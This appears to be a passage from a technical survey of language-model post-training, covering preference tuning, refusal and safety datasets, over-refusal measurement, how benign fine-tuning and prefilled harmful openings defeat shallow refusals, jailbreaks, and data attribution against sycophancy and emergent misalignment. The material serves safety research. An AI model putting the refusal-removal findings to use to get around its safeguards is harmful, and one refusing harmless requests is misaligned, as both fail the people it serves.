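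In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which part of the gap between chosen and rejected responses helps reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics. Pairs from two weak models helped about as much as pairs that matched correct DeepSeek-R1 solutions with incorrect ones. They then sorted one model's solutions by whether the final answer was right. Training on pairs with a correct solution chosen over an incorrect one raised the mathematics score from about 71.1 to 73.0, and pairs with two incorrect solutions raised it to 71.9. Even choosing incorrect solutions over correct ones helped a little.

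Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning and less from the final answer. The results with reversed pairs are also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because incorrect solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average. Some of the gain may come from running DPO on mathematical traces, regardless of which solution in each pair is preferred. Reversed pairs lowered the average in Geng and colleagues' experiments on general skills.

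### The trouble with a single pair of models

The strongest evidence against delta learning as a general recipe comes from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026). Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues started with the preference set that Ai2 had built, using a judge and many models, for its 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. They kept the prompts but replaced the chosen responses with ones from Qwen3-4B and the rejected responses with ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Six small chat models all improved on average with the original data. With the new pairs, three got worse, and the others stayed flat or improved much less.

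The result also held for other pairs of generators. On Ai2's 1-billion-parameter SFT model, the original data raised the average score on four tests by 4.80 points, while data from single pairs of models, including Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

Curci and colleagues blame habits that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. If the two write independently, the accuracy of guessing the chosen response from headings alone is

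½ + ½ × |0.7 − 0.3| = 70%

When the same two models write every pair, adding prompts doesn't weaken the correlation between headings and preference. With many generators, a model that often uses headings sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so the correlation mostly cancels out. Some of it will remain if the better models also use more headings.

The habits can be very strong. On mathematics questions, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish chosen from rejected answers using only formatting, such as bold type and hash signs. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another. Models trained on single-pair data became about 27 points better at ranking their training pairs than models trained on the judged data, but did no better on tests.

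This evidence is circumstantial because nobody removed the formatting differences and retrained. But mixing generators helped, as the explanation predicts. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by test scores and drew each pair from two different tiers, without a judge. Three of four students improved more than with a single pair of generators. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82. The judged data still did much better.

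This is hard to reconcile with the results of Geng and colleagues, who also tested an Olmo 2 SFT model on Ai2's prompts. Training on pairs that preferred Qwen2.5-3B's responses to Qwen2.5-1.5B's gave a score of 55.0, about the same as the 54.8 from judged data. However, their student had 7 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, and Curci and colleagues didn't try the pair of generators that had worked best for Geng and colleagues. Curci and colleagues also switched off the generators' reasoning, so their results don't directly contradict the gains that SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 got from reasoning traces.

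Taking preference pairs from just two models is an easy first attempt, but it can fail, and the training curves will look excellent even when it does. For Olmo 3's Instruct version, Ai2 combined such pairs with judged pairs from many models and found that the gains added to each other. Combining them seems the better default where several suitable generators exist.

### APO-zero and length normalization

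The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. It can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed two losses that also control the direction. APO-zero is

loss = −σ(β × log-ratio of chosen) + σ(β × log-ratio of rejected)

It rewards a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response, each on its own. APO-down is

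loss = σ(β × log-ratio of chosen) − σ(β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected))

It lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one further. Here are the three losses for two possible outcomes, with β at 0.1:

| Log-ratio of chosen | Log-ratio of rejected | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | −20 | 0.018 | −0.76 | −0.10 |
| −20 | −60 | 0.018 | −0.12 | −0.86 |

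The DPO loss is the same in both rows and close to its minimum of zero, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. But in the second row, the chosen response has become half a billion times less probable than it was. APO-zero would keep raising that response's probability.

APO-zero suits chosen responses that are better than the model's own, and APO-down suits those that are worse. Training on GPT-4-turbo's revisions gained 7.65 points with APO-zero and lost 1.05 with APO-down. APO-down did best on judged responses from other models, about 80% of which came from models weaker than the student. SmolLM3 learned from the much larger Qwen3-32B, so APO-zero was the natural choice.

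Length-normalized DPO keeps the DPO formula but divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. The undivided log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so if training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 400-token response gains 4 and a 50-token response gains only 0.5. Plain DPO can therefore widen the margin with small per-token changes when the chosen response is long. Dividing by length removes this advantage for long responses.

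The division also changes the scale of β. If the chosen response in the first example has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50, the log-ratios per token are 2/200 = 0.01 and −1/50 = −0.02. Their difference is 0.03, so the same margin of 0.3 requires a β of 10, and a β copied from a plain DPO recipe would be about a hundred times too small.

### Filtering the pairs

Chosen and rejected responses need different filtering. For Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, Ai2 filtered only the chosen responses for irrelevant topics and wrong identities, since a flaw in a rejected response may sharpen the contrast. It decontaminated all the prompts. Filtering can also introduce bias. If a program deletes empty or garbled text from only one side, such faults on the other side help predict the label. In Olmo 3's pairs, the remaining faults are in the responses that the model should avoid, which is usually harmless.

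Wrong labels matter more, as with the inverted UltraFeedback scores described earlier. A judge can check a sample for pairs in which the weaker model gave the better response.

A judge can also select the pairs whose two responses differ most in quality. Lee and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B rate 16,500 pairs on five aspects of reasoning, then trained on the pairs with the largest rating gaps. Training on the top 1,000 pairs raised scores on hard mathematics by up to 2.3 points. With 5,000 pairs, the model came within 0.65 points of the 60% it reached with the full set. Selecting by whether each reasoning step follows from the last gave the most consistent results.

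That comparison includes the full set and the untuned model but not 5,000 random pairs, which may well be nearly as effective as the selected ones. Hugging Face varied the number of pairs for SmolLM3 from 2,000 to 340,000 and found performance stable, with a modest drop above 100,000 pairs when reasoning was on.

### Longer responses

Chat models often write longer responses after preference tuning. Some of this comes from judges, which tend to favour length, but pairs made without a judge can have a larger bias. Curci and colleagues measured it in characters:

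| Source of the pairs | Chosen response is longer | Median difference |
|---|---|---|
| Many models and a judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| Olmo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 |

DPO can lengthen or shorten a model's responses, depending on the preference pairs. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments, it lengthened them by an average of 966 characters when the chosen responses in the pairs were revisions, and by 341 when a judge had picked between the model's own responses. When the judge had picked between other models' responses, DPO shortened the trained model's responses by 158 characters.

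Length normalization reduces length bias but doesn't fix every problem with a set of pairs. Curci and colleagues used it in all their runs, and single pairs of models still did badly, including the Olmo 2 pairs with no difference in length.

Balancing the data addresses the problem more directly. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 8,000 of 10,000 pairs. Keeping the other 2,000 and a random 2,000 of the 8,000 leaves a balanced set of 4,000. Hugging Face's results on the number of pairs suggest that dropping 6,000 should do little harm. However, the gap in quality may be smaller in pairs where the chosen response is shorter, so it is worth comparing a model trained on the balanced set with one trained on a random 4,000 of the original pairs.

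### SmolLM3's settings

Hugging Face chose its loss with a small experiment. For direct responses, it used Tülu 3's preference pairs for precise instructions. For reasoning, it generated new responses to the same prompts with the two Qwen3 models. After one epoch, APO-zero raised IFEval by 15 to 20 points over the SFT checkpoint, both with reasoning on and with it off. APO-zero also did best overall on tests of other skills. As with Tülu 3's SFT data, some of the IFEval gain probably comes from prompts that resemble the test.

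The learning rate mattered most. Hugging Face tried rates from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. A rate about ten times lower than in SFT improved the model with reasoning on or off, while higher rates made it worse at reasoning. With reasoning off, 5 × 10⁻⁶ scored best, but mostly because of a single coding test, so the final runs used 1 × 10⁻⁶. For other models, Hugging Face recommends scanning rates 5 to 20 times below the SFT rate.

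These settings may not carry over to every architecture. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, called experts. Its developers reused Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, and DPO at first left the model less accurate than the SFT checkpoint, though the same recipe hadn't done this to a dense model. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the experts, which they had tuned for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. After they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved the responses without harming reasoning.

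### Merging checkpoints

SmolLM3 handled long texts less well after preference tuning, and merging checkpoints restored this ability, as described earlier. The preference data may have contributed to the decline, along with the mid-training on reasoning, because it contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens and the model is meant to handle 128,000.

The merge took two steps. Hugging Face first averaged several APO checkpoints into a "soup", then combined the result with the mid-training checkpoint:

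final weight = 0.9 × weight in the soup + 0.1 × weight in the mid-training checkpoint

A weight that is 0.50 in the soup and 0.30 in the older checkpoint becomes 0.48 in the merged model. The merged model matched the base model's score on RULER, a long-text test, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and it kept its other skills.

Averaging can work here because both sets of weights come from the same training run and are still close to each other. The individual weights of two separately pretrained models would not correspond. The shares of 0.9 and 0.1 came from trial and error, but each trial requires only an evaluation, so a merge takes little compute to try whenever a late stage damages an earlier skill.

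### The stages on a smaller model

Siri, in *From Base to Reasoning Model*, repeated the SmolLM3 recipe on a Llama 3.2 base model, with one person and one machine with eight GPUs. The introduction gives the model's size as 3 billion parameters, but the set-up and the analysis both refer to the 1-billion-parameter version, so the scores presumably belong to that one. They are percentages, with reasoning on where Siri separates the modes:

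| After | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| Mid-training | 34 | 26 | 26 | 15 |
| SFT | 36 | 28 | 27 | 46–52 |
| APO | 37 | 27 | 21 | 55–61 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72 | 60 | 27 | 57 |

The ranges reflect different figures in Siri's account. The 61 for APO is with reasoning off. GSM-Plus is a harder version of GSM8K that adds distracting details to the problems.

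Each stage mainly improved the skills covered by its training data. Mid-training improved arithmetic reasoning, and SFT improved instruction following. APO improved instruction following further but left mathematics performance unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which used only mathematics problems, nearly doubled the GSM8K score. The GPQA scores are not very informative, because guessing scores 25% and the test has only 198 questions.

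These results may understate what preference tuning can do. It requires holding a reference model in memory alongside the model being trained, so Siri cut the maximum length from about 24,000 tokens to 8,000 and removed the longer examples. Most of the reasoning data is long, so the remaining examples favoured short, direct responses. That would explain why APO's best IFEval score came with reasoning off. A developer with little memory could compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them, and train without keeping that model loaded.

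### Fresh responses instead of fixed pairs

A fixed set of preference pairs becomes less useful as the model improves, because the model stops making the mistakes in the rejected responses and makes new ones that the pairs don't cover. In an experiment by Meta researchers, reprinted by Hugging Face, DPO on fixed pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 47.4 to 53.7. With new pairs from the current model at every step, the score reached 58.7, and with new pairs only every 100 steps, it reached 58.9. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, scored 58.1. Most of GRPO's advantage over DPO on fixed pairs can therefore come from fresher data.

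Reinforcement learning can also make responses too long. Hugging Face later applied GRPO to SmolLM3's direct mode on mathematics problems. Although reasoning was off, the model began to write long chains of reasoning full of "Wait", because these earned more reward. The developers added a penalty that starts at a set length and grows to −1 at the maximum length. With a limit of 2,500 to 3,000 tokens, responses stayed reasonably brief, and the model's AIME 2025 score was still nearly double its score after preference tuning. Training both modes together remained unstable.

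On-policy distillation needs neither preference pairs nor rewards. The student model generates a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a stronger teacher model. The last step of MiniCPM5-2B's training works in a similar way. The student gets feedback on each token it generates, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one reward for the whole response. On-policy distillation also needs only one response per prompt, while GRPO compares several.

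Alibaba used it for the smaller Qwen3 models. Hugging Face reprints the comparison, in which both methods start from a model already trained on a teacher's responses:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

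Distillation won on all four tests with a tenth of the GPU-hours, not counting those used to train the teacher, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning. Developers who can download a strong teacher don't need to repeat that training, but those working at the frontier have no such teacher and still have to do reinforcement learning first.

The method can also undo forgetting. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal data, which sharply lowered its IFEval score, and then restored most of its old behaviour with a short round of distillation. The main practical obstacle is that the student and teacher normally need the same tokenizer, so the teacher usually has to come from the student's own model family. Hugging Face has since published GOLD, a variant that works across different tokenizers.

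## Refusals and safety examples

A chat model learns to decline harmful requests by training on refusal examples. Each example pairs a harmful prompt with a response that declines it, usually with a reason and an offer of other help. In one example from 2023, the prompt is "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The assistant apologizes, declines because burglary is illegal, and offers to help with something legal.

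### How many examples it takes

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment on adding safety examples to fine-tuning data. They took 2,000 questions from a dataset in which paid workers had tried to get harmful responses out of a model. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote each question as an instruction and wrote a safe response, and the researchers reviewed the responses by hand. They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 examples from the cleaned version of Alpaca and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the mixture with LoRA.

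Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2% to 5% of the training set) reduced it substantially. Ordinary skills didn't suffer, with an AlpacaEval score of 30.2 without safety examples and 33.0 with 2,000. But the model trained on 2,000 safety examples was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless test prompts.

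Models trained on the original questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten ones. The training responses also have to be real refusals. When Bianchi and colleagues tested MPT-7B-Chat, whose training data included conversations in which the assistant dodged harmful questions, it often replied that it didn't understand the request.

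A few hundred safety examples are probably not enough for a chat model today, because the experiment covered only direct requests. Users also try jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play.

### The safety data in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Ai2 uses far more safety examples, many of them with disguised requests:

| Dataset | Prompts | Tülu 3 | Dolci Think (7B) |
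|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | Requests to decline for many reasons, with harmless counterparts | 10,983 | 10,227 |
| WildGuardMix | Direct and disguised, harmful and harmless | 50,000 | 38,315 |
| WildJailbreak | Direct and disguised, harmful and harmless | 50,000 | 41,100 |
| Total | | 110,983 | 89,642 |

CoCoNot goes beyond harm. It includes questions with missing information, questions nobody can answer, and requests that treat the assistant as a person.

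When Lambert and colleagues left all three safety datasets out of Tülu 3's SFT mixture, the 8-billion-parameter model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its average on the other eleven tests fell only from 57.1 to 56.5. Few other behaviors change so directly when their training examples are removed, as the next section shows. The model probably still scored 74.7 partly because other data in the mixture contains refusals. Bianchi and colleagues saw something similar in Guanaco, an early model trained on part of OpenAssistant. It gave only 24 unsafe responses to the 50 malicious instructions, although nobody had deliberately added safety examples.

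Safety data appeared to hurt other skills more in Ai2's Olmo 3 ablations. Adding it to the Instruct base mixture lowered the coding score from 23.2 to 14.0 and IFEval from 61.7 to 56.0. However, safety data may have made up half of that mixture, compared with 12% of Tülu 3's. In the Think experiments, adding safety data raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 33.0. That base mixture contained only reasoning data, so almost any conversational data would have helped, and multilingual chat data raised the score to 30.2.

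Later training stages change the safety scores again:

| | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, six safety tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Do-Anything-Now (jailbreaks) | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, safety average | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, safety average | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

Most of the safety points Tülu 3 lost after SFT were on jailbreak tests, while its score on XSTest, which also checks for excessive caution, rose. A developer who tests safety right after SFT, and not again after later training, may therefore overestimate how well the finished model resists jailbreaks.

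These tests are also fairly close to the training data. Two of the six come from the same projects as WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Lambert and colleagues also used the classifier from *WildGuard* (2024), the project behind WildGuardMix, to identify refusals.

Olmo 3 Think scores much lower than Instruct despite its 90,000 safety examples. The teacher may be part of the reason, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses. If DeepSeek-R1 complied with a harmful prompt, the example trained Olmo to comply too. *ThinkSafe* (2026) avoids an outside teacher by having the model being trained write its own refusals, including the reasoning. A guard model (a classifier for harmful text) then filters them. Qwen3-4B's safety scores were nearly the same with either of two guard models.

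### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. If 40 prompts in a training set contain the word "kill" and 38 of them have refusals as responses, a model that refuses whenever it sees "kill" will match the training data on 95% of these prompts, so training does little to make it use the rest of the prompt. Adding 36 harmless prompts about killing weeds, killing time or killing a frozen program, each with a helpful response, lowers the share of refusals to 38 of 76, exactly half. The model then has to use the rest of the prompt to determine whether to refuse.

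XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and it also includes 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts include double meanings ("Where can I shoot a photo?"), figures of speech, harmless targets, and questions about historical events. Ai2 reports the share of all 450 prompts that the model handles correctly. A model would score 44% by refusing everything and 56% by refusing nothing.

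Tülu 3 scored 90.4 after SFT, which means it made about 43 errors. Even if all of them were over-refusals, the model would have declined only 17% of the safe prompts. Safety data made up 12% of its training mixture. The share was 9% for the LLaMA model that was overcautious on more than half of a smaller, early version of the test. The models differ in other ways, but a large share of safety data evidently doesn't have to cause over-refusal. Lambert and colleagues credit contrasting harmless prompts, such as those in CoCoNot, with helping to prevent it.

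Ordinary harmless data, such as questions about recipes and grammar, is a poor substitute for harmless prompts that contain words like "kill", because it doesn't teach a model how to handle those words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the phrases in harmful training prompts that a model comes to associate with refusing, then builds harmless prompts around them. On Llama and Qwen models, 248 of these examples gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness than about 22,000 from Alpaca, which left strong over-refusal.

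*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical framing. The model generates four responses to each prompt, and a response that isn't a refusal becomes the training target. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and the procedure kept 91% of the prompts. If refusals were spread randomly across prompts, the model would refuse all four times on only about one prompt in a thousand. The discarded 9% must therefore be prompts that this model refuses almost every time. These are the prompts it most needs to learn from, and a second teacher could write responses to them.

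Later tests are harder than XSTest. WildJailbreak's test set has 210 harmless prompts written in the form of jailbreaks, and OR-Bench is a larger collection of harmless prompts that seem harmful. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) reports that a Qwen model trained only on refusals declined 65.6% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The paper's full method adds harmless data and an analysis of the intent behind each request. This method raised the refusal rate on harmful requests disguised with slang, technical language and other means from 38.7% to 63.6%. It did not reduce refusals of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, 69.7% of which the model still declined.

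XSTest is also small and public, which makes it easy to contaminate. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trains on 250 seemingly toxic XSTest prompts and apparently uses the same 250 as one of its five over-refusal tests, so only the other four are useful for judging the method.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data, and this can remove refusals even when the data is harmless. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two chat models on random Alpaca examples. They then measured how often each complied with the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a set of 330:

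| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful compliance | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful compliance | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6 | 7.3% | 74.3 |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0 | 63.6% | 69.7 |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0 | 57.9% | 50.6 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2 | 4.5% | 74.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3 | 9.1% | 71.7 |

Extra refusal training before fine-tuning gave little protection. A Llama model trained on 10,000 additional refusal examples complied with none of the requests at first, but with 59.6% of them after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

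Training was aggressive in these runs, with five passes over the data and a full fine-tuning learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, above the best rates in the SFT studies described earlier. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score was little better than guessing, so the training had damaged far more than refusals. But after 100 examples, Qwen's refusals had collapsed while its MMLU score had fallen only about five points, so refusals seem to degrade before other abilities. LoRA's advantage is uncertain because the LoRA runs may have learned less. Guo and colleagues used a LoRA learning rate only four times the full fine-tuning rate, although LoRA usually works best at ten times or more.

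In Ai2's evaluations, Qwen2.5-7B scores 73.4 on the safety tests. OpenThinker3-7B, the same model fine-tuned on the OpenThoughts reasoning data, scores 31.6.

Other results are much milder. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three ordinary tasks. Its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, but only to 3.3% after training on GSM8K's mathematics problems. Gemma-1.1-7B stayed below 3% on all three tasks. By contrast, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K. The size of the effect is hard to predict from the dataset's name, so it makes sense to test refusals after every fine-tuning run.

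A content filter won't stop benign examples from weakening a model's safety, because they contain nothing harmful to detect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) instead scores individual examples by how much they degrade safety. This kind of selection may help somewhat. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples, its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for randomly chosen examples.

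### Why the first few tokens matter

Qi and colleagues offer an explanation for why refusals are so fragile: safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. The probability of a harmful response is a product:

P(response) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Suppose a model begins a harmful response with probability 0.5 and, once it has begun, continues it with probability 0.2, so the overall probability is 0.1. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the overall probability falls to 0.0002. The model now looks safe, but it is just as likely as before to continue a harmful response that has already begun.

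Several measurements support this. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In harmful responses, the chat model's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's much more in the first few tokens than later on. When a response already contained five tokens of harmful text, the chat model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time.

The opening also has a strong effect in base models, which have had no safety training. The table shows how often two of them gave harmful responses when the researchers supplied the first words:

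| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In pretraining text, a speaker who says "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely goes on to do what they just declined to do. A model can therefore learn to refuse by learning little more than to start its response with a phrase like this.

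Standard training doesn't correct this. People who write SFT examples have no reason to begin a harmful response and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful response, so it gets no penalty for how it would continue one.

Guo and colleagues found further signs that ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of a model's ability to refuse in place. In the weakened Llama model, internal signals favouring refusal still rose through the layers, but those favouring compliance rose higher. Starting the response with an apology cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained with 10,000 extra refusal examples. In a version with only 256, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words don't fully determine whether the model refuses.

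They also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the weakened one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing at the first token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model computes its next-token probabilities directly from those activations, so copying them would restore almost any behaviour at that position.

### Protecting refusals during later training

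The simplest protection is to include safety examples whenever the model is trained further. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and that 50 were enough after 5,000. MMLU scores rose slightly with the safety examples, but one Llama model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a reading test. The researchers measured usefulness with knowledge and reading questions, which wouldn't reveal over-refusal. A developer who copies this approach should also include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and run XSTest to check for over-refusal.

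Safety examples can teach a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful response. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which the response may start with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before turning into a refusal, and computed the loss only on the refusal. They mixed these with ordinary Alpaca prompts and the model's own earlier responses to preserve its normal behaviour. After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a five-token harmful opening 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its other scores hardly changed. The model also lost somewhat less safety in later fine-tuning on harmless data.

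The same researchers designed a loss that protects the first five tokens during fine-tuning. It multiplies each token's usual gradient by

2 × σ(β × (log-probability under the original model − log-probability under the new one))

where σ is the function from the DPO loss. At the start, the two models agree and the factor is 1. Suppose training has made a token e (about 2.7) times as probable as before. With β at 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, the factor drops to 0.24 and the token has little further effect. With β at 0.1, the setting for later tokens, it is still 0.95.

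After training on dialogue summaries, Llama 2's harmful compliance was 3.2% with this loss and 23.4% without it, while its summary score was 50.1 rather than 51.7. The drop on GSM8K was larger, from 41.7% to 37.4% of problems solved, and the loss prevented a rise in harmful compliance of less than two points. Gemma's scores barely fell on any task. For mathematics data, ordinary SFT with a few safety examples mixed in seems the better first choice.

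Other researchers have moved safety data to earlier stages. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) put safety text into the last part of pretraining for a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. This slightly reduced general ability, and DPO reduced it almost no further. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) added the data in mid-training and included a demanding test, SFT on 10,000 general prompts with no safety examples. Any method meant to produce lasting refusals should be tested this way, because many users' fine-tuning data will also lack safety examples.

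### The limit that open weights impose

All of these protections depend on whoever runs the training. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can require a protective loss or add safety examples to every customer's data. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave both out and also change the system message or remove any separate filter.

Deliberate retraining is harder to resist than accidental damage. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to refuse partway through a response was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. No choice of SFT data described here prevents someone with the weights from training refusals away, and the maker can't recall downloaded copies.

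Refusal examples are still worth including because most people use a chat model as released. These examples determine how the model responds to a teenager who asks something dangerous, or to a customer of a company that deployed it without considering such requests. But developers deciding whether to release the weights should assume that some users will have a version that doesn't refuse, so refusal training won't keep those users from getting dangerous information the model has learned.

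## Removing or replacing examples to remove a behaviour

In 2026, several groups tried to remove traits from chat models, such as flattering users or disputing today's date, by looking for the examples that taught them, deleting those examples and training again. This failed for most broad traits, although leaving the safety datasets out of Tülu 3 had sharply lowered its safety scores. Keeping the prompts and replacing the responses with another model's worked much better.

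Suppose a model often tells upset users "Your feelings are valid", and its developer wants it to stop. The developer measures how often the phrase appears in responses to a hundred test prompts, then uses training data attribution to score how much each training example contributes to it. The developer then deletes the top-scoring 10% of examples, retrains from the same starting point with the same settings, and repeats the test. A control run deletes a random 10% instead, because training on less data can by itself make the phrase less frequent. If the rate drops from 60% to 45% with the filter and to 46% with random deletion, the scores were barely more useful than chance for choosing which examples to delete.

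### Scoring examples for a trait

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the main scoring methods. For the simplest, an LLM judge, they had a Gemini Flash model rate each example from −5 to 5 against a description of the trait. They told it to ignore the topic and look for indirect signs, such as deferring to the user or avoiding disagreement, because an example about tax law can still teach a model to be too agreeable.

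Influence functions use gradients instead:

influence = −(behaviour's gradient)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (example's gradient)

The behaviour's gradient describes how the trait changes with each model weight, and the example's gradient describes how the loss on that example does. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A positive score means that giving the example slightly more weight in training would strengthen the trait. Without H, the score is essentially the gradient comparison that LESS uses to select data for a target task.

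Including H can change which example scores higher, as in this invented model with two weights. Raising either weight strengthens the trait equally, so the behaviour's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (−2, 0) and example B has (0, −1). Without H, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, A's score drops to 0.5 and B's stays at 1. Changing the first weight raises the loss on the rest of the training data more, so A moves the model less despite its larger gradient. H is far too big to compute for a real model, so researchers approximate it with a method called EK-FAC.

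The cheapest methods use the model's hidden states. A persona vector is a direction in those states that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers find it by averaging the states over responses that show the trait and subtracting the average over responses that don't. To score a training example, a program computes

v · (state for the training response − state for the model's own response)

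where v is the persona vector and the model's own response is what it writes to the same prompt before training. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8). In one example, the training response has the state (3, 1) and the model's own response has (2.5, 1). Their values along v are 2.6 and 2.3, so the score is 0.3. In another, the states are (1, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), with values of 1.8 and 0.7, so the score is 1.1. The first training response shows more of the trait, but the model already writes that way, so the second has more to teach it.

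*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) timed these methods on 1,000 examples. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, the persona vector score took 142, and a version that skips the model's own response took 57. At those speeds, scoring the 2.27 million examples in Dolci Think would take about 30 days with influence functions and 36 hours with the fastest method. Both would probably take longer in practice because reasoning traces are long.

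They also showed why such a simple method can work. They started from the influence formula and replaced the behaviour's gradient with the gradient of the model's activation along the persona vector. They then assumed that the loss curves equally in every direction, and ignored differences in how a weight change affects the test prompt and the training example. This reduces the formula to how far training on the example would push the hidden states along the vector, which the difference between the two responses roughly estimates.

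### Deleting data known to be harmful

Researchers usually test attribution on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful example, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. This test is convenient because the researchers added the harmful examples themselves and know which ones they are.

Rosser and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones from UltraChat. They deleted the 6,000 highest-scoring examples under each method, retrained, and had GPT-4o grade 800 answers to general questions:

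| Method | Harmful examples deleted | Harmless examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

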